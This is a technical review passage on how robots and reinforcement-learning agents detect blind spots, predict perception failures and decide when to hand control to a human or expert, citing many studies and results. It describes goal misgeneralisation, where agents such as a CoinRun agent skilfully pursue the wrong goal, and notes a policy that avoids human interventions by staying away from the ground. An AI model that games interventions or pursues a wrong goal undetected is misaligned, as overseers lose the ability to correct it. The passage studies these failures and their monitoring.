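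Demonstrations may also never reach the states where the agent errs, and reviewing doesn't solve this. A good driver who hears an ambulance pulls over early, so the recording never shows the car blocking the ambulance. Corrections follow the agent's own route and get closer to the danger, but the person must pay constant attention and normally steps in before the agent reaches the worst states.

### Results in two games

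In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. In the altered version, some fruit on the right side is bad, and the agent loses 100 points for being directly under it. The agent's inputs give the positions of the paddle and the fruit but not the type of fruit. In Flappy Bird, the agent flies a bird through gaps between pipes and learns to approach them from high up. The altered version has copper pipes that cause dangerous wind, so the bird must approach those from low down. The inputs don't include the pipe's material.

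A program trained on the altered game with the missing information played the person. A strict version accepted only the best action, while a lenient version rejected only serious mistakes. The table shows how well the model identified blind spots in Catcher among observations without feedback. The F1 score combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of blind spots found, and a perfect score is 1.

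| Source of labels | F1, strict | F1, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged directly | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, actions compared | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations, differences reviewed | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

Random states gave the best results by far, but people don't normally give feedback that way, and putting a real car in random states would be dangerous. With the lenient program, reviewing the demonstrations made the model worse because it removed the false alarms and left very few "bad" labels to learn from.

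Ramakrishnan and colleagues also compared expectation maximisation with two simpler methods. One took a majority vote on the labels for each observation, and the other passed every raw label to the classifier. Expectation maximisation did much better than both on random states, where the majority vote mostly produced the label "safe" because safe labels usually outnumbered unsafe ones. With demonstrations and the lenient program, expectation maximisation only matched the majority vote.

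The team then let the agent ask for the best action whenever the model predicted a blind spot. These are the results in Flappy Bird:

| Agent | Score, strict | Share of steps with a question | Score, lenient | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Model from corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Model from demonstrations, actions compared | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
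| Model from demonstrations, differences reviewed | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |

With lenient corrections, the agent closed 58% of the performance gap between never asking and always asking, while asking on only 14% of its steps. Also in the lenient case, the agent did worse with the reviewed demonstrations than with no model. The demonstrations marked the start of the approach as safe, so the agent flew high without asking. The experiments didn't include an agent that asks equally often at random, which would have shown how much the choice of when to ask matters.

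### When is a question worth its cost?

If p is the probability that the agent's next action is a mistake, and the helper's answer is always right, then the agent should ask when

$$p \times \text{cost of a mistake} > \text{cost of asking}$$

Suppose a car meets 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are ambulances. The car loses 1 point for asking a question and 50 for failing to pull over for an ambulance, so it should ask whenever p, the probability that a vehicle is an ambulance, is above 2%. Of the 1,000 vehicles, 100 are large and white, including 9 of the ambulances. For a large white vehicle, p is 9% and the expected loss from driving on is 4.5 points, so the car should ask. For the other 900, p is about 0.1% and the expected loss is 0.06 points, so it should drive on. With this policy, the car loses 100 points for questions and 50 for the one ambulance it misses, or 150 in total. It would lose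 500 if it never asked and 1,000 if it always asked.

The rule requires the probability of a mistake, which is different from the probability of a blind spot. Both groups of vehicles contain an ambulance, so both are blind spots by the formal definition. A model that identified blind spots perfectly would trigger a query for all 1,000 vehicles and do worse than one that never triggered any.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues left this trade-off to future work, and their classifier treated missed blind spots and needless questions as equally bad. Planners called competence-aware systems do weigh the trade-off. They act alone, act under supervision, ask for approval or hand over the task, depending on which option has the lowest expected penalty. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), a simulated delivery robot learned to predict how a person would respond to its actions.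 After 450 episodes, it chose the best option by this measure in nearly every situation.

### When nothing visible marks the danger

The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. In the example, most ambulances are large and white, so the model can predict mistakes from size and colour without recognising an ambulance. If ambulances instead looked like any other traffic, one would be among the 100 large white vehicles and nine among the other 900, and the probability of a mistake would be 1% in both groups. The expected penalty for driving on would always be 0.5 points, so the car would never ask and would lose 500 points. If the penalty for a mistake were 200 points instead of 50, the car would ask every time. More labels wouldn't help, because no observation would indicate a higher risk than any other.

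*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that treats inconsistent human feedback as a sign that a robot's model is missing a feature. The system then searches the robot's unused sensor data for a feature that explains the feedback. Suppose a delivery robot asks permission to open closed doors, and a person approves half the time. If the robot's model doesn't include the size of the door, the answers seem random. Adding size reveals that the person approves every light door and no heavy ones. In simulated deliveries, this method improved the robot's performance. But the system can't add a feature that no sensor measures. It could also easily miss the ambulances, because feedback that is 99% consistent looks like ordinary noise.

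The glass wall that caused errors in one PRM-RL robot's position estimate is a more promising case. If a person stopped the robot there each time, those stops would provide the evidence missing from the simulator's records. The robot's estimated position, though wrong, would still roughly identify the place, so a model given that position could learn to request help near the wall without any information about the curtains behind it.

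### Fallible helpers and better labels

*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) addresses the case where the human also has blind spots. It simulates a car that handles trucks well but has never encountered an ambulance, and a human driver with the opposite weakness. The system first imitates the human's demonstrations to find features that the human uses and the car ignores. It then trains one model to predict the car's mistakes and another to predict the human's, and gives control to the car or the human, whichever has the lower predicted risk. In this driving task and a version of Catcher, it did almost as well as the best possible switching between the two. It doesn't handle situations where both would fail.

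The choice of features was crucial. The trees were green in the simulator but red in the demonstrations and the final test. When the team skipped feature selection, the supervisor learned a shortcut of its own, associating red trees with the car's mistakes and always giving control to the human. The quality of the features also limits the system. The researchers note that with a detector that recognises 30% of ambulances, the system could hand over control only in those cases.

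*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) showed in the original games that better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. When the demonstrator in Catcher chose randomly among acceptable actions instead of always taking the best one, the labels became more varied. The model's AUROC for telling blind spots from safe observations rose from 0.60, little better than guessing, to 0.96. But the agent's score fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were, so it set the cutoff too high, and the agent asked for help on 15% of steps instead of 29%. Using a third of the label budget on optimal demonstrations, to estimate how common blind spots are, greatly improved the score.

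The same paper also addresses states the agent never reaches because a correction interrupts it. The program estimates how the game moves from one state to the next, then copies each bad label to the states the agent would probably have reached without the interruption. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent run into danger to collect labels. Combining demonstrations with corrections also helped. The team had not tested any version with real people or robots, and expected that some labels would end up on the wrong action because people react slowly.

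### Takeovers on real robots

*LaND* (2020) applies a similar idea to a real robot on pavements. It trains a network to predict which actions will make a human monitor switch off the robot's autonomy, then plans actions that avoid this. The robot navigated better than ones trained by standard imitation or reinforcement learning. When it predicts a switch-off, it picks another action rather than asking for help. This works only if the sensors reveal the danger and a safer action exists.

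Recent work more often uses takeovers to change the policy itself. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a wheeled delivery robot from scratch in a real corridor, with about seven minutes of human supervision. The training gives high values to the person's actions and low values to the robot actions they overrode. The table compares this method with imitation of a similar amount of human driving, over 20 trials per task.

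| Task | Imitation | Learning from takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

The imitating robot got stuck facing walls and stopped for no reason. Peng and colleagues suspect that it relied on irrelevant image details that change with the lighting. A person who takes over can correct this habit where it causes trouble, without knowing which details the robot relied on. This approach suits the corridor because the camera and depth images show the obstacles. It wouldn't solve the ambulance problem, where the policy's inputs are the same in both cases.

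A separate module can also learn from human interventions while the policy stays fixed. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) trained a model on interventions to guide a frozen robot policy. This raised the policy's average success on four tasks from 69% to 78.5% with ten intervention episodes per task, and to 90.5% with fifty.

A robot can need fewer takeovers without having learned its task. In a landing example from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a policy can avoid interventions by landing well or by staying away from the ground. Many experiments also still replace the person with a program. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) uses both people and programs in a driving simulator, because tests with people take longer and vary more. Such programs may intervene at different moments from real people. Peng and colleagues' simulated expert took over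 when the agent chose an action the expert would rarely take, whereas the participants in *Q-OIL* tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. A model trained on the participants' takeovers might therefore learn to recognise stalls better than confident mistakes, such as driving past an ambulance.

A person who judges only simulated movements also can't correct for collisions that the simulator doesn't show. *CueLearner* (2025) collected labels for 500 actions in under 40 minutes, with each action marked as correct or as needing a turn to one side. It used the labels to start training a navigation policy entirely in simulation, then ran the policy on a real ANYmal. The robot crossed several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. The paper attributes these to the simulator's simplified model of the robot's shape, which doesn't touch anything during the same movements.

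## Planning routes around predicted perception failures

A robot can learn about some of its mistakes without a person to label them, for example by checking its distance estimates against a more accurate sensor. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, used error labels collected this way to build CPIP, a planner that avoids routes where the robot's depth perception is likely to fail. In introspective perception, a separate model learns to predict a perception algorithm's errors from the same sensor data.

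The robot has two cameras. A stereo algorithm matches small areas of the left image to areas of the right image and calculates distance from how far each area has shifted. This often fails on blank walls, where every area looks alike, and on shiny floors. The stereo algorithm and the local planner, which steers around the detected obstacles, are both hand-designed. Stereo errors can make the robot hit a wall it didn't detect or get stuck behind an obstacle that isn't there.

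### From doubtful image patches to risky routes

CPIP starts with a patch network, which estimates the probability that the stereo distance is wrong in each 70-by-70-pixel square of the left image. Rabiee and Biswas (2019) introduced this kind of network in *IVOA*. They drove a robot with stereo cameras and a Kinect depth camera for more than 1.4 kilometres. A program compared the stereo and Kinect results for whether each spot on the floor was clear, and labelled the matching image patch as correct, a false alarm or a missed obstacle, producing about six million labelled patches. The errors that the network predicted most confidently involved reflections or glare, and dark edges at the bottom of walls. The robot needs the Kinect only for training, so an operator could fit depth cameras to a few robots and copy the trained network to the rest.

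A wrong distance doesn't always cause a navigation failure, so CPIP also has a failure predictor that estimates whether the doubtful patches will cause one. It combines two networks. The first receives all the doubtful patches in their original positions on an otherwise blank image, and the second receives them one at a time. A warning counts only if the second network identifies at least one patch as a possible cause. To create the training labels, a human operator signalled each failure while the robot drove, and the program linked it to the doubtful patches seen shortly before.

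The third part is a route graph, in which each connection has a travel time and a probability of failure. CPIP distinguishes catastrophic failures, such as collisions, from those a person can fix by freeing the robot. The planner picks the route with the lowest expected cost, which includes recovering from failures. PRM-RL leaves its roadmap unchanged after simulated trials, but CPIP keeps updating the failure probabilities as the robot drives.

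### Updating the risk of a route

Let $p_0$ be the failure probability that every connection starts with, $p_t$ the estimate from the latest observation alone, and $b_t$ the belief after combining all observations so far. The update is

$$\log\frac{b_t}{1-b_t} = \log\frac{b_{t-1}}{1-b_{t-1}} + \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Each term is the logarithm of the odds of failure, which is the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. Robots have long used the same formula to build maps from range readings, as *Learning to Represent Surroundings, Anticipate Motion and Take Informed Actions* (2024) describes.

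Suppose a corridor starts with a failure probability of 1%, and the first image gives an estimate of 30%. The belief before that image equals the starting probability, so those two terms cancel and the new belief is 30%. If a second image also gives 30%, the belief rises to about 95%.

This jump is correct if the images are independent. The 30% estimate already accounts for the rarity of failures. To raise the odds from 1 to 99 to 3 to 7, the first image must be about 42 times as likely in a dangerous corridor as in a safe one. A second independent image multiplies the odds by 42 again, to about 18 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

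But if both images show the same patch of glare, the second adds no information and the belief should stay at 30%. Rabiee and colleagues assume in their derivation, without saying so, that each observation is independent of the earlier ones. Their formula counts trips along a connection rather than camera frames, which reduces the problem, but a robot that passes the same wall twice will probably make the same error both times.

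Counting the evidence twice can change the route. Suppose the corridor takes 60 seconds, a detour takes 90, and a failure adds another 60 seconds while someone frees the robot. With a 30% risk of failure, the corridor takes an expected 60 + 0.3 × 60 = 78 seconds, so the planner chooses it. With a 95% risk, the expected time is 117 seconds and the planner takes the detour. The robot then stops using the corridor and collects no more evidence about it. Clean images wouldn't correct the mistake even if the robot did collect them, because CPIP updates the belief from an image only when the estimated risk of some failure exceeds its starting value.

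More data can make up for a wrong independence assumption, but only if the data are accurate. According to *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* (2012), maps built from laser readings work well despite such assumptions because accurate readings quickly outweigh them. Maps built from sonar can lose whole walls, because a pulse that bounces away from the sensor looks like free space. A patch network that always misjudges the same reflection is more like sonar than laser.

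### Tests in a simulated city and two buildings

Rabiee and colleagues tested CPIP in different places from where they trained it. In AirSim, a simulator with realistic images, a car drove through a city. A wheeled Husky robot then drove through a 60-square-metre indoor maze and around an entire building floor of more than 400 square metres, where it covered over 1.5 kilometres.

The main comparison was with a planner that counts past failures on each connection and avoids connections where failures are common. The failure numbers below are calculated from the avoided failures that the paper reports.

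| Test | Tasks | Completed with CPIP | Completed with failure counts | Failures with CPIP | Failures with failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 3 | 17 |
| Maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 0 | 4 |
| Building floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 0 | 4 |

In simulation, failures fell from 17 to 3, a reduction of 82%, which matches the paper's claim of "more than 80%". The robot tests are small, but they also showed fewer failures.

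CPIP also settled on good routes quickly. On tasks that both CPIP and the counting planner completed, CPIP's average time in all three tests was within 4% of that of an ideal planner, which had the true failure probability of every connection from the start. The counting planner took 22% longer than the ideal planner in the maze, where getting stuck once adds a lot to a short trip. In simulation, CPIP was noticeably slower than the ideal planner only when the car entered a part of the city for the first time and had to change its route after spotting a hazard.

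The failure predictor was less accurate than these results suggest. When the simulated car drove every connection 50 times, the predictor correctly identified each type of failure a little over 70% of the time, yet CPIP avoided 75 of 78 failures. CPIP probably did better because many tasks pass the same hazards. A robot that misses a hazard once may recognise it on the next trip, and if it fails there, the operator's signal also raises its belief that the hazard is there. Most prediction errors involved hazards that looked very different from the training examples.

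### What failure counts miss, and what they catch

*The STRANDS Project* (2016) describes robots that used the counting approach while working in everyday buildings for long periods. Each robot logs the duration and outcome of every trip along a connection. A statistical model then predicts how the chance of success varies over time, and the planner favors quick, reliable connections.

These records are tied to particular places, so in a new building the robot has to fail before it can learn where the risks are. CPIP instead ties failures to what the cameras see. If a blank white wall caused a collision in one building, the system can avoid a similar wall in another.

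Using images doesn't guarantee this transfer. Rabiee and colleagues also trained a single network to predict failures directly from full camera images. It did about as well as CPIP in the city where both were trained, but much worse in a new one. The network may have learned a shortcut, such as associating failures with the buildings in the background. CPIP's failure predictor can't easily learn such a shortcut, because it only receives the parts of the image where the patch network predicts a depth error.

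Failure counts, like the restart timer for stalled cars, work regardless of cause, so they include failures caused by a learned shortcut. If a robot keeps looking for the fridge in a red bedroom because it learned that kitchens are red, the count for that trip will rise as long as something detects the failures. CPIP's patch network would not flag them, because the estimated distance to every red wall is correct. CPIP could still learn from an operator's interventions, but that would also be a form of failure counting.

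Even when a policy hasn't learned shortcuts, a perception monitor can't catch every failure. *CovNav* (2026) classifies the failed episodes of an object-search system on three sets of simulated homes. Perception errors caused 45% to 52% of the failures. In another 28% to 35%, the layout trapped the agent. The remaining fifth or so involved wrong inferences, including cases where the system's fast mode was wrong with high confidence.

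### What could replace the second sensor?

CPIP monitors a stereo depth estimator rather than an end-to-end navigation policy, and it needs a second sensor accurate enough to trust. Error predictors can also be trained for neural networks, so the estimator's hand-designed algorithm is not what prevents CPIP from being used on a learned policy. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) trained an error predictor for GA-Net, a neural network that estimates depth. The predictor's F1 score was 0.65 in a simulated neighbourhood where neither network had trained, slightly below its 0.69 in familiar surroundings. Comparing the outputs of three GA-Nets scored 0.72 in both places but took nearly 15 times as long to compute.

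The main obstacle is that a sensor can check a distance estimate but usually can't check whether a policy's action is correct. A depth camera can confirm that a doorway is two metres away, but not that a robot looking for a fridge should go through it. To monitor a policy that has learned a shortcut, a supervisor would need another source of labels.

One candidate is consistency over time. Rabiee and Biswas compare a robot's early estimates with later ones, which are usually better because the robot has seen more. With training data labelled this way, a real robot using camera-based positioning travelled 621 metres between tracking failures instead of 357. But Rabiee and Biswas still used a laser scanner to check the camera's estimated movements before trusting the labels.

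In *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, Tsai (2026) uses consistency between viewpoints to train a network to recognise unreliable depth readings. A program projects earlier depth images into the current view. A real wall stays in the same place as the robot moves, while a false reading caused by glare drifts. This keeps a faulty sensor from supplying the labels for its own errors. When Tsai added artificial errors lasting three frames, a filter that only smoothed readings over time let 45% of them through. With the check across viewpoints, fewer than 1.2% got through, even when the errors lasted five frames.

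This check works only if the error changes as the robot moves, and many shortcuts produce errors that don't. A red bedroom looks red from every angle, so a policy that misclassifies it as a kitchen because of its color would pass the check.

Another option is to flag situations that differ from the policy's training data. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) rejects paths near image regions where it rates the perception model's competency as low, and backs the robot up if no path remains. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) adds a warning to end-to-end navigation policies, using only recordings of successful driving. It retrains each policy to compress the image into a short code that keeps mainly the information needed to choose an action. Training also pushes the codes of familiar scenes towards a standard distribution, so a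 code far from that distribution suggests an unfamiliar scene. A heat map shows which part of the image triggered the warning, and a hand-written rule makes the robot turn away from that area or back up.

On a Spot robot, the system detected 90% to 100% of each type of failure in the test, including blacked-out cameras, blocked paths and people who suddenly stepped close. It then recovered, or correctly asked for help, in 70% to 100% of trials. In 18 detected encounters with people or other moving obstacles, one policy recovered 17 times with the heat map and 11 times when it picked its response at random.

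However, compressing the image could hide a shortcut. If wall colour alone predicts the right action in training, the code may discard information about the furniture. A green kitchen might then produce nearly the same code as a green bedroom, and the warning score would stay low while the robot went to the wrong room. Wang and colleagues didn't test policies with planted cues, so we don't know how often this would happen.

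The outcome of the robot's own attempts is a more direct substitute for the second sensor. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trains a small network on a policy's internal activity, using runs labelled as successes or failures, to predict failures and their type before they happen. Several recent systems for off-road robots learn which ground is passable from where the robot has already driven. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) does this while the robot is driving, and reports better routes than earlier methods on two robots in three environments. *TravSUITE* (2026) also estimates risk and fills in unseen parts of the map, but it can't assess anything beyond the edge of its local map.

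Such labels have gaps too, because a robot can't safely drive into hazards to collect examples of failure, as *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) points out. The labels also depend on what counts as success. *FLINT* (2026) notes that one method marks spots where a robot's foot landed safely, another marks stretches driven without a crash, and a third marks anything that looks like ground the robot has already crossed. A large robot that can flatten a bush will label bushes as passable, which is wrong for a smaller one.

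Simulation can supply the missing failures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) grouped the collisions of a camera-based navigation policy in simulated offices without predefined categories. The groups included featureless surfaces, thin protruding objects and misjudged narrow gaps, which a planner could treat as warning signs in a new building. But this method starts from runs that the simulator recorded as collisions, so it would miss any shortcut that the simulator scores as a success.

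## Learning when to hand control to an expert

A program can record a collision or a wrong distance estimate, but some policies fail without producing such errors because they still move skilfully, only towards the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, where an agent in new surroundings gets stuck or does nothing sensible. An expert who knows the real goal could take over from an agent pursuing the wrong one, but a supervisor has to recognise when that is necessary.

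### Skilled movement towards the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels, then changed one thing about the goal.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right end of the level, next to a wall | The coin is anywhere the agent can reach | Ran to the right end and generally ignored the coin |
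| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line is at a random spot | A yellow gem and a red line are at random spots | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys, and only opening a chest earns a reward | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

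Each agent trained on 100,000 levels, so it saw plenty of variety in everything except the goal. The 89% excludes runs where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same preference for colour in a much simpler maze, 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends. Even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the two objects before time runs out, so we would learn very little from counting arrivals.

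The CoinRun agent might have learned to look for the wall or to move right. To find out which, the team made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through it every time. The critic, a network used in training to estimate future reward, had learned something different from the agent. Its estimate peaked just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the estimate across 950 images.

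In one robot demonstration, such an estimate fell when people blocked a doorway, so a supervisor might be able to use it. In CoinRun, however, it would mislead the supervisor, because it is highest near the end of the level, after the agent has run past the coin.

More varied training helps a lot. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But in the maze with cheese, the agent relied on location until the cheese could appear over quite a large area. All of these fixes require someone to suspect that the agent is relying on the goal's position. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, instead describes an agent that kept learning on the test levels without any reward information and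 generalised to the correct goal. It still needed access to levels in which the coin had moved.

### Why nothing looks wrong

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, written τ. Either the agent is pursuing some goal, or it is a "device" that reacts to its surroundings in a fixed way without one. Averaging over all possible goals R and all possible devices d gives

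$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

where η is how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. The team tried this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that the path is goal-directed |
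|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal after it has moved | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A monitor that measures how purposeful the movement is would detect the wandering path, but it would score a purposeful path to the wrong destination as highly as one to the right destination. Only the reward distinguishes those two paths, and computing it requires knowing the real goal.

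### Hesitation and novelty

Without the reward, a supervisor can check whether the policy hesitates or whether its input looks unfamiliar. To measure hesitation, it uses the policy's raw scores for each action, called logits. If $z_i$ is the logit for action i, then the policy picks that action with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Common confidence measures include the highest probability, the margin between the two highest probabilities, the highest logit, and the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Entropy is also common, and is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. These measures can disagree, as three invented sets of logits show.

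| Logits for four actions | Highest probability | Margin | Highest logit | Log of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 95% | 93 points | 5 | 5.05 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 49% | 0 points | 5 | 5.71 |
| 1, −3, −3, −3 | 95% | 93 points | 1 | 1.05 |

The probability and the margin fall when two actions have similarly high scores, as in the middle row. The other two measures fall when every score is weak, as in the bottom row, which can happen if the network doesn't recognise much in the image.

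Novelty detection compares the current input with the training data. Deep SVDD, a common method, trains a network φ to map all training observations close to one central point c. The anomaly score of a new observation x is its distance from that centre,

$$\text{score}(x) = \lVert \varphi(x) - c \rVert^2$$

and the supervisor calls for help when the score exceeds a threshold. The input can be the camera image or the policy's internal features, which are the numbers its network computes from the image.

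Each signal works better for some shortcuts than others. When two cues that a policy uses suddenly conflict, its action probabilities may even out, which a confidence check could detect. This conflict can't arise if the policy uses only one cue. A novelty detector might respond to a green kitchen in the wall-colour experiment, but only if its input still contains both the colour and the furniture. It may also respond to a new carpet that makes no difference to the task.

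Either signal may not change when a familiar cue stops indicating the correct route. Suppose a robot that learned to follow green doors enters a building where door colour is random. It has seen green doors thousands of times, so it may go through the next one without triggering either signal.

### An agent that can ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested these signals on a CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the right end of the level. They ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin at random locations. The mentor was another agent, trained on such levels. Whenever the signal crossed its threshold, the mentor chose the next action, and control then returned to the weaker agent. The team did not penalize requests for help but compared methods at equal request rates.

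The thresholds came from the original game. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asks for help whenever its confidence is as low as it was in the least confident 20% of training steps. In the original game, the agent would therefore ask on 20% of steps, and all of those requests would be false alarms because nothing has changed. At every threshold, the agent asked on almost the same share of steps when the coin was moved. Moving the coin therefore hardly changed the agent's overall confidence, and the number of requests is almost useless for detecting that something is wrong.

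The agent collected more coins with any of the five confidence measures than without help, and the measures did not differ significantly. But the timing of its requests was also poor. It mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle. Help at the wall still improved the score, presumably because the mentor could sometimes walk back. Such late help would not work for a robot that had already driven down a staircase, because it could not go back up.

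A novelty detector on the agent's internal features did better than the confidence measures. A detector on raw images barely beat them, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. But asking for the expert at random moments clearly beat the confidence measures and did about as well as the detector on internal features. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the mistake.

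According to the paper's summary, methods based on the agent's internal state trigger requests for help only after a mistake. The evidence supports this for the confidence measures, but not for the detector on internal features, which triggered requests throughout the level. Those requests came early enough to help, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between them and the coin, so they did not indicate where help was needed.

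The team trained two supervisors by reinforcement learning on the changed levels, with the mentor present, to see how much better a supervisor could do. These "skylines" are a reference point rather than a practical method, since a real robot can't train in advance on unexpected conditions.

| What the supervisor receives | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
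| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weaker agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both supervisors did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor alone. The supervisor with the raw image learned to ask the mentor for help when the coin was present. The supervisor with internal features asked for help near ledges instead, where the mentor's jumps often landed on a coin.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weaker agent's features don't represent the coin at all. That is plausible, since going to the wall earned the same reward in training as looking for the coin, but the evidence is indirect. Many coins in the changed levels were on ledges, so asking for help near ledges earned a high reward, and the supervisor may have learned to do only that even if the features contained a faint trace of the coin. Training a small classifier to detect the coin from the features would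 have been a more direct test. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it, so the network may have responded to it somewhat.

If the conclusion is right, no threshold on this agent's confidence or features could detect the moved coin. The information is lost before it reaches the supervisor, so the supervisor would need its own view of the game.

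### Training without meeting the expert

CoinRun is only one game, so Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), a benchmark with 19 tasks. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the trained agent (the "novice") or an expert acts, and it can later return control to the novice. The coordination policy is trained with access only to the novice and the novice's training tasks. The expert and the changed tasks are not used until the test.

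Expert time has a price. Let R̄ be the expert's average reward per step and α a number between 0 and 1. On every step in which the expert acts, the reward is

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar{R}$$

For example, an expert that earns 10 points in 50 steps has an R̄ of 0.2. With α at 0.5, each step taken by the expert deducts 0.1 points, so calling it for all 50 steps leaves 5 points. If the novice can handle 40 of the steps, calling the expert for only the other 10 leaves 9 points. The benchmark scores each method over a range of values for α because expert help is a greater burden for some users than for others.

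Choosing a threshold is awkward when neither the expert nor the changed tasks are available. Danesh and colleagues solve this with a rehearsal:

1. The training tasks stand in for the changed tasks.
2. The fully trained novice stands in for the expert.
3. A weakened novice, which has had less training, stands in for the real novice.

The program runs the weakened novice 64 times, takes candidate thresholds from the distribution of its scores, and keeps the one that earns the most reward in rehearsal. The team wanted the weakened novice to do as badly in rehearsal as the real one does in the test, but they accepted any that earned up to five times as much reward, provided this was at most half of what the novice earned in training. They had seen the rehearsal work poorly in many environments where they couldn't construct such a novice, so they excluded those environments, which makes the 19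 tasks a favourable selection. The procedure also requires knowing in advance how badly the novice will do.

A more serious limit for detecting shortcuts is that an agent with a shortcut skillfully does the wrong thing, while an undertrained agent is merely clumsy. If the coin is at the right end in every training level, it is also there in every rehearsal, where running right is still correct. A threshold chosen this way would therefore be suited to detecting clumsiness, which also seems to be mainly what most of the test tasks require. For instance, the listed change in the benchmark's CoinRun task is from easy levels to hard ones, and the grid tasks get larger grids.

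### How far the practical methods fall short

The practical methods were thresholds on five confidence measures, Deep SVDD with various inputs, and calls to the expert at random moments with a tuned frequency. As in the CoinRun study, the reference was a supervisor trained with reinforcement learning on the changed tasks with the expert present. Its policy is near-optimal but not proven to be the best possible. The table compares it with the best practical methods on eight tasks: two small grid worlds, a climbing game and five robot-arm tasks.

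| Task | Change in the test | Best practical result against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Grid grows from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 | Equal, using the highest logit |
| LavaGap | Larger version with a longer lava gap | Close, using the margin or Deep SVDD |
| Climber | Harder levels | No significant difference, using confidence |
| Packing boxes | New shapes and colours | Reference 13.7% better |
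| Separating piles | New shapes and colours | Reference at least 20.9% better |
| Assembling kits | New shapes and colours | Reference at least 30.7% better |
| Putting a block in a bowl | New shapes and colours | Reference at least 35.1% better |
| Stacking a pyramid | New shapes and colours | Reference at least 40.3% better |

In the box-packing task, even the weakest version of the reference scored 0.83, while the best practical method scored 0.73. Using confidence to decide when to call the expert worked well where the agent visibly hesitates when making mistakes, such as at the edge of the lava. Across the 19 tasks, no method ranked first in more than three, and calling the expert at random moments beat more sophisticated methods in several.

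Danesh and colleagues then asked which part of the practical methods was at fault. Choosing the threshold with the real expert and the real test tasks, instead of in rehearsal, barely improved results except in CoinRun and one other game. Replacing the thresholds with the supervisors trained by reinforcement learning improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 tasks. The team concludes that a single threshold is too simple a rule.

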